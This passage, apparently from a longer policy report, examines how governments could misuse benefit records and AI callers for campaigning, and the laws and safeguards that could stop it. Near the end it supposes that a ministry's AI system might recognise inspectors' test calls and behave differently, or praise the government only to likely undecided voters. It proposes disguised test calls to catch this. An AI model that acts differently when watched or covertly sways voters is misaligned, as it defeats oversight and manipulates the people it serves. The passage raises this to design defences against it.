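Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that contests of persuasion could come to depend on who has access to the best AI, so that a campaign with a better system beats a rival with a better case. In the earlier British experiments, switching to a newer version of GPT-4o increased persuasion about eight times as much as using personal data did. An incumbent might therefore gain more by limiting its rivals' access to good AI than by keeping its records to itself. It could, for example, ban campaign chatbots as a threat to fair elections while exempting government information services, much as Hungary exempted government messages from its campaign rules. This advantage disappears where every party can buy the same models.

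Simon thinks the greater danger is that careless use of AI by governments, parties and the media will erode trust in all of them. Benefit offices are widely trusted, but if pensioners learn that calls about their grants may also be campaign calls, some will stop answering, including some whom the office is calling to say they are owed money. Distrust could hurt the ruling party, or help it if disillusioned opponents stop voting.

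Simon also points to elected leaders who break the law and ignore courts with apparent impunity, and calls the persuasive power of AI "the least of anyone's problems" by comparison. Davidson and colleagues worry about the same leaders. They disagree with Simon less about whether chatbots win elections than about whether AI will one day let such leaders rule without anyone's cooperation, a question that studies of campaigns cannot answer.

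## Laws that keep government records out of campaigns

A legal firewall is the set of rules and institutions that keep government records away from party campaigns. The rules can limit which records the state collects and links, what officials may later use them for and what messages officials may send. They can also give benefit recipients a remedy when officials break the rules. Limits on collection are the hardest to evade, because nobody can misuse a record that doesn't exist. But a benefits office has to know who a pensioner is and where to send her money, so most of the protection has to come from the other rules.

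### Collecting and linking records

West Germany planned a census for April 1983. The census law also let local officials use people's answers to correct their registers of residents, and let other authorities receive some of the data. The Federal Constitutional Court suspended the census after many complaints. In its judgment of 15 December 1983, it allowed the count itself but struck down these additional uses. It held that people have a right to "informational self-determination", which means that they can, in principle, decide for themselves who may know and use facts about them. The court reasoned that people who can't tell what the authorities know about them may stop attending meetings or joining groups.

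Under this judgment, a German office that collects a fact under one statute can't share it with another office merely because both belong to the government. The second office needs its own legal basis, and parliament has to define the purpose. The court applied this even within a town hall, where the staff who handle census answers must work separately from other departments. German lawyers call the principle "informational separation of powers".

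The principle restricts linking records but does not forbid it. A 2021 German law made the tax identification number a common key for dozens of registers, although the federal data protection commissioner objected. Each exchange of data still needs a legal basis, and the reform includes an online "data cockpit" where people can see which authorities have exchanged their records. But a common number makes files easy to join, as India's Aadhaar number does, so the protection depends on officials obeying the law. The American Privacy Act also restricts sharing between agencies, though each agency can add to its own list of exceptions.

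Separate files have drawbacks for the people in them. A pensioner who moves has to report her new address to several offices, and all of them might fail to notice that she qualifies for a heating allowance she has never claimed.

### Using records for a new purpose

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, contains the best-known version of purpose limitation. An authority must specify its purpose when it collects personal data. To judge whether a later use is compatible with that purpose, it must consider how closely the two purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect the person, and what safeguards exist.

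Suppose the housing office wants to contact the pensioner for one of three reasons. A reminder that her grant application lacks a form serves the original purpose. A notice about the heating allowance serves a new but closely related purpose and could only help her, so it would probably be compatible. Praise for the prime minister has no link to paying her grant. She wouldn't expect it from the housing office, and it might make her think the money depends on her politics.

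A government can try to get round the rule by obtaining people's consent. Hungary's data protection authority accepted a vaguely worded tick box on the vaccine website as permission for messages on any subject, until a court disagreed four years later. Under the GDPR, consent must be specific and freely given, and according to the regulation's preamble, people are rarely free to refuse a public authority. National parliaments can also pass a law authorising a new use of the data, if it is necessary and proportionate for an aim such as public security or public health. Winning an election isn't one of these aims, but a ruling party could describe its campaign messages as public information.

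India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 gives the state more freedom. Section 7(b) lets state bodies process personal data without fresh consent when providing a subsidy, benefit, service, certificate, licence or permit. This applies if the person previously agreed to such processing for any benefit, or if the data is already in an official government database. The Internet Freedom Foundation notes that state bodies must still meet standards on accuracy, security, notice and complaints.

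The government can therefore take a phone number that a family gave for a cooking gas subsidy and use it for a housing scheme. This could help the family get a second benefit without another form, but it also gives the government a broader contact list. The Internet Freedom Foundation thinks the national outreach of 2024 might have fitted section 7(b), because a government can present a survey about six schemes as part of providing them. The section doesn't cover a political party that uses the same list for its own campaign. But the foundation warned in The Wire that a ruling party could use its powers under the Act to share records with its affiliates.

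Section 17(2) contains two wider exemptions. The national government can exempt any state body it names from the whole Act, on grounds such as security or public order. The Act also exempts research and statistical work, as long as nobody uses the data to make decisions about a particular person. Officials might use this second exemption to find out which groups of recipients are unhappy with the government. The ruling party could then aim its appeals at those groups without seeing any individual's file.

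Most of these provisions don't apply yet. In November 2025 the government brought into force the sections that create a Data Protection Board and delayed most of the others, including sections 7 and 17, by eighteen months. The delayed sections are scheduled to take effect in May 2027, after the 2026 state elections but about two years before the next general election is due.

### Sending political messages

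The main European rules on targeted campaign messages are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). They have applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*.

The regulation covers almost every message from a "political actor", a term that includes parties, candidates, elected politicians and members of a government. It also covers anyone else's messages if they are "liable and designed to influence" votes or legislation. Official information from a ministry or minister is exempt only if it isn't designed to have such an influence. Regulators judge this by the content, sender, audience and timing, including whether an election is near.

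A ministry's email can therefore count as political advertising. If the ministry's own staff write and send the email, the ministry doesn't have to label it as an advertisement, because the labelling rules apply only to advertising provided as a service. But the targeting rules also cover in-house work. A footnote in a draft of the European Commission's *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025) confirms that they bind national authorities.

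Under these rules, a sender may use personal data to target an online political advertisement only if

- it collected the data from the person herself,
- she explicitly and separately agreed to its use for political advertising, and
- it does not profile her using sensitive data, such as her health, ethnicity or political opinions.

A party with a leaked list of pensioners fails the first condition. The housing ministry meets it, but would still need each pensioner's separate consent. Parties can send newsletters to members and subscribers without meeting these conditions, as long as they don't use personal data to select recipients within those groups or to vary the message.

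Senders must also disclose which groups they targeted, what kinds of data they used, how many people they reached and whether they used AI to choose recipients. Researchers, journalists, election observers and rival parties can request this information free of charge. An opposition party could learn that a ministry had messaged 200,000 people whose grants were late, but not what an AI system told each of them. These disclosures restore part of the public scrutiny that the court in *Brown v. Hartlage* relied on.

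The targeting rules apply only to online advertising. The regulation doesn't define "online", but it exempts newsletters, which suggests that email counts. An ordinary phone call or a posted letter probably doesn't. This distinction makes little sense for conversational AI, because the same system can use the same file to make the same argument by phone or in a web chat. A government helpline might also avoid the rules if its AI system praised the prime minister to every caller, because it wouldn't be using personal data to choose who heard the praise.

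National data protection authorities enforce the targeting rules. The European Data Protection Board (2026), which brings these authorities together, was still gathering evidence for its guidelines in March 2026, a few weeks before Hungary voted.

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence elections or how people vote, except for tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software that plans canvassing routes. Makers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, control the quality of their data and allow for human oversight, but the Act doesn't ban using these systems to persuade voters. An amendment has postponed the rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to an updated timeline in the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). France's next presidential election is due before the rules apply.

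Few AI systems may ever count as high-risk under this definition. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* repeats the organisation's earlier judgment that classing any AI application this way is very difficult. A ministry can describe its chatbot as a tool for answering questions about pensions, and the chatbot's praise for the government would then look like a side effect.

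Two other parts of the AI Act already apply. Since February 2025, the Act has banned systems that exploit people's age, disability or economic situation to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. An AI caller that frightened poor pensioners with false threats to their benefits might break this ban, but ordinary praise wouldn't. Since 2 August 2026, people must also be told when they are dealing with an AI system, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests that this notice won't make the system less persuasive.

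Some countries restrict what governments may publish, whatever data they use. In 1977 Germany's Constitutional Court found that the federal government had violated the parties' right to equal opportunity by praising its own record in advertisements and brochures before the 1976 election. A German government may explain its policies, but it may not campaign with public money, and it must show extreme restraint as an election approaches.

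India's Supreme Court set a similar standard in 2015, when it ruled that government advertising must not promote the ruling party. It isn't clear that this covers a phone call to one person. The Model Code of Conduct is stricter about publicity at public expense, but it applies only once the Election Commission announces an election, which in 2024 was 34 days before voting began. The code has no statutory basis, and the Internet Freedom Foundation points out that it doesn't cover how parties find and contact voters.

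The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, and ODIHR published joint guidelines on administrative resources in 2016. These resources include staff, money and offices, as well as the prestige of public office. The guidelines recommend an explicit legal ban on using them for a campaign, and advise governments against making major announcements meant to favour one party during a campaign. They call for independent enforcement but aren't binding, and Hungary still had no explicit ban in 2026.

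### Remedies after the message has gone out

Europeans can complain to a data protection authority, sue the organisation that misused their data and claim compensation. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a case against Austria's postal company, which had used statistics to estimate which parties people favoured. A man whom it had linked to a party he disliked claimed €1,000 for the distress. The court ruled that a breach of the GDPR isn't enough for compensation and that he had to show actual damage, but that the damage didn't have to be serious.

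Fines are a weaker remedy against governments. Each EU country can decide whether its data protection authority may fine public bodies, and Germany generally doesn't allow it. Even where a ministry is fined, the money stays within the state, and the party that gained the votes pays none of it.

Indian recipients will have fewer options under the new Act. The national government appoints the members of the Data Protection Board, which can impose fines of up to 2.5 billion rupees (about $30 million). The fines go to the government, and the Act provides no compensation for individuals. It also prevents civil courts from hearing cases within the Board's powers.

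People also need to know what happened before they can complain. Indian officials at first withheld most details of the 2024 outreach, for reasons including commercial confidence, cabinet secrecy and personal privacy.

### One call under each set of rules

Some calls could fall between administration and campaigning. For example, three weeks before an election is announced, a housing ministry's AI system might phone the pensioner, correctly tell her that her grant arrived on 3 February, say that the prime minister's leadership made this possible and ask whether she has any questions. The call would not mention the election or any party.

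| Rules | Do they forbid the call? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Probably | Whether the regulator accepts that praise is incompatible with administering a grant |
| German constitutional law | Probably | How close the election is and whether the praise counts as campaigning |
| EU political advertising regulation | Probably not by phone; probably in an email or a targeted online chat | Whether the message is online and designed to influence votes |
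| EU AI Act | No | The system has to identify itself as AI |
| India's data protection act | Not before May 2027, and perhaps not afterwards | Whether the praise counts as part of providing the benefit |
| India's Model Code of Conduct | No | The election has not been announced |
| Venice Commission and ODIHR guidelines | They advise against it | Whether national law contains a similar ban |
| US Privacy Act and Hatch Act | Probably not | The agency uses its own list and doesn't mention the election |

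If the system phoned a month later, the Model Code of Conduct would apply and India's Election Commission could order the calls to stop. If party workers phoned from a copied list, European law would treat the party as a separate user of the data with no right to hold it. India's data protection act should treat the party the same way from May 2027.

Nearly all these rules would allow the call at any time if it left out the praise. The call might still win a few votes by reminding the pensioner of the grant, but a ban on telling people about their own benefits would be hard to defend. Whether the call is legal therefore depends mostly on one short sentence, which the ministry can make vaguer. For example, "Your government is working for you" contains no name and no claim about the election, but many listeners would take it as praise for the party in power.

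### Safeguards that could close the gaps

An independent custodian could hold recipients' contact details and send messages for ministries. A ministry would submit the text, the group it wanted to reach and its reason, and would never receive those details. This might have prevented Telangana from reusing voters' photographs, which were on the state government's own servers. The arrangement would also have made it harder for party leaders in Andhra Pradesh to see the volunteers' survey data.

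The custodian shouldn't also hold the benefit files, because it would then become the kind of single data holder that the German court rejected, and a very attractive target for hackers. But splitting the data would slow down help, since a caseworker who noticed that 300 pensioners had missed a deadline would have to ask another agency to contact them.

Tamper-evident logs would record who opened or copied a file. Each new entry would include a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the entry and the previous code:

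hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ).

If someone altered entry 500, its code would change, and so would every code after it. The office could send the latest code each day to a court, the auditors and the opposition parties. They would learn nothing about pensioners from the code, but could use it to prove that someone had rewritten the log.

Such a log could have shown whether the Aadhaar records in the TDP's app came from a government server. It might also have helped the US Social Security Administration find out what its DOGE team had shared. But a log can't show why an official opened a file, and it misses anyone who photographs a screen or copies data outside the system. Logs can also reveal private facts, such as someone's application for a disability benefit. Staff who fear an investigation may be reluctant to open files, even to look for people who are missing out on benefits.

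A law could stop politicians from using benefit notices to claim credit by requiring fixed, neutral wording. It could limit notices to the amount, the date, the reason for any change, the recipient's rights and a contact number, and ban politicians' names, photographs and slogans. These rules would have kept out the praise in Orbán's letter to parents, the photograph in the Kerala messages and most of the American Social Security email. The Philippines has a similar ban for its cash transfer programme.

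A conversational AI system can't read from a fixed text, because it has to answer whatever callers ask. The law could instead require it not to mention politicians or parties, and inspectors could test it with invented cases. If the system praised the government in 1% of calls, inspectors who made 300 test calls would have about a 95% chance of hearing it do so at least once. They would need to call from ordinary numbers, or the system could recognise them and behave differently. They should also pose as different kinds of callers, since a system might praise the government only to people whose files suggest they are undecided voters.

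Strict rules on wording could make benefit notices less helpful. A standard text telling a pensioner that she "may be eligible for further support" is safer for the ministry than a call explaining that she could get 40 a month for heating, but she is less likely to act on the text. The rules should therefore allow any true fact about a person's entitlement and restrict only political content.

A longer pre-election ban would reduce the value of early messages because persuasion fades. If the AI's effect in the British experiments shrank by the same proportion each month, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months, about 68% of it would remain after two months and 32% after six. A six-month ban would have covered all of India's 2024 outreach, which began about two months before voting started. A longer ban would do less against threats, which people may believe for as long as the party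 can carry them out.

Banning all contact in the six months before an election would hurt people who are missing benefits they are owed. Suppose that 200,000 people a year, spread evenly over the year, claim a benefit worth 50 a month because the office contacts them. The ban would delay 100,000 of these claims by an average of three months, and the claimants would lose 15 million if the office didn't backdate the payments. A permanent ban on political content in benefit messages would avoid this loss. It would also cover early elections, for which a six-month ban couldn't start on time because only the prime minister knows the date in advance.

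Giving all parties equal access is more difficult. Futurium's *How GovTech and AI Creates an Electoral Advantage*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, proposes giving every party the same anonymised data. That data could show a challenger which districts have many late housing grants, but not whom to call. Giving every party the names, as Congress demanded in Chhattisgarh, would remove the incumbent's lead in reaching people but not its control of the payments. It would also expose pensioners' details to every party and to anyone who stole a copy.

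A law could instead give opposition parties access to the same channel. If a ministry sent a political message to people on benefits, the custodian of their records would have to send them a reply from each opposition party. In Hungary, this would have let the opposition reach everyone on the vaccine list. In the extended version of Kunievsky's model, it would also bring the rivals' costs closer together, removing the advantage of locking in opinion. However, recipients would get several political messages instead of one, and might start to ignore messages from their benefits office.

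The same post suggests that people who design or manage government data systems should wait a set period, such as five years, before running for office. A similar rule for contractors could have stopped the callers in Chhattisgarh from moving straight from the state's payroll to the BJP's. But such rules would make it harder for governments to hire good engineers, and five years is a long time to deny someone the right to stand for election.

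A right to sue would let recipients act when officials won't. The women of Garapadu recovered their benefits by going to court. The ruling on Hungary's vaccine list came only after two elections had passed, so courts would need the power to stop messages within days.

Compensation of €50 each for 6.5 million recipients would come to €325 million. Taxpayers, including the recipients, would bear the full cost unless the law recovered some of it from the party that benefited. Fear of large claims could also lead benefit offices to send fewer useful notices. A law could avoid this by protecting offices that send accurate notices without political content.

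### If the ruling party controls the regulator

A ruling party that controls the regulator may be able to break these laws without punishment. It can also use them against its rivals, for example by having the regulator investigate every opposition petition while ignoring the government's emails. Strict data laws could then increase the ruling party's advantage.

Hungary's parliament elects seven members of the election commission for nine years by a two-thirds majority. This rule normally forces parties to compromise, but it can fail when one side is large enough to meet it alone, and Fidesz and its ally held two-thirds of the seats for most of their time in office. The current seven members took their seats in October 2022, so their terms run until 2031, well after the defeat of the government that supported them. It would be safer to give several parties one seat each on the commission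 and let no party fill a majority of it, however many seats that party holds in parliament.

Clear rules give a biased regulator less discretion. A regulator can more easily argue that an email served the public interest than deny that it contained a politician's name. According to ODIHR, Hungary's election law was so incomplete that many decisions on campaign complaints rested only on general principles such as fairness and equal opportunity. Clear rules alone wouldn't have been enough in Hungary, because the commission refused on technical grounds to consider half of the complaints it received before the 2026 election. People would also need to be able to take the same complaint straight to court.

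Human Rights Watch proposed that Hungary's data protection authority publish a plan for auditing every party, then carry out the audits and report before the next election. If the authority audited only the opposition, the public could see that it had departed from its plan. Human Rights Watch also urged the European Commission to take legal action against Hungary because the authority wasn't independent. A ruling party can't appoint a foreign court's judges, but such cases usually take years, and countries outside the EU have no equivalent process.

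Several domestic bodies can also share the power to stop a message. If three independent bodies each had a 30% chance of stopping it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If a fourth body loyal to the ruling party could overrule them all, the chance would fall to almost zero. In Hungary, the Constitutional Court made the final decision on the government's emails in 2022. Giving more bodies the power to object therefore helps only if the ruling party doesn't control the body that makes the final decision.

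Some safeguards depend less on any regulator. Officials can't abuse a link between two files if nobody has created it. Opposition parties that hold the daily codes from an access log can show that someone has changed the log, even if the data protection authority refuses to look. This evidence may have no effect while the ruling party stays in power, but it can support prosecutions later, so officials who expect a change of government have a reason to refuse illegal orders. They have less reason to refuse as the party's hold on power becomes more secure. In Venezuela, where the government overrode an election defeat, a better data protection law would have made little difference.
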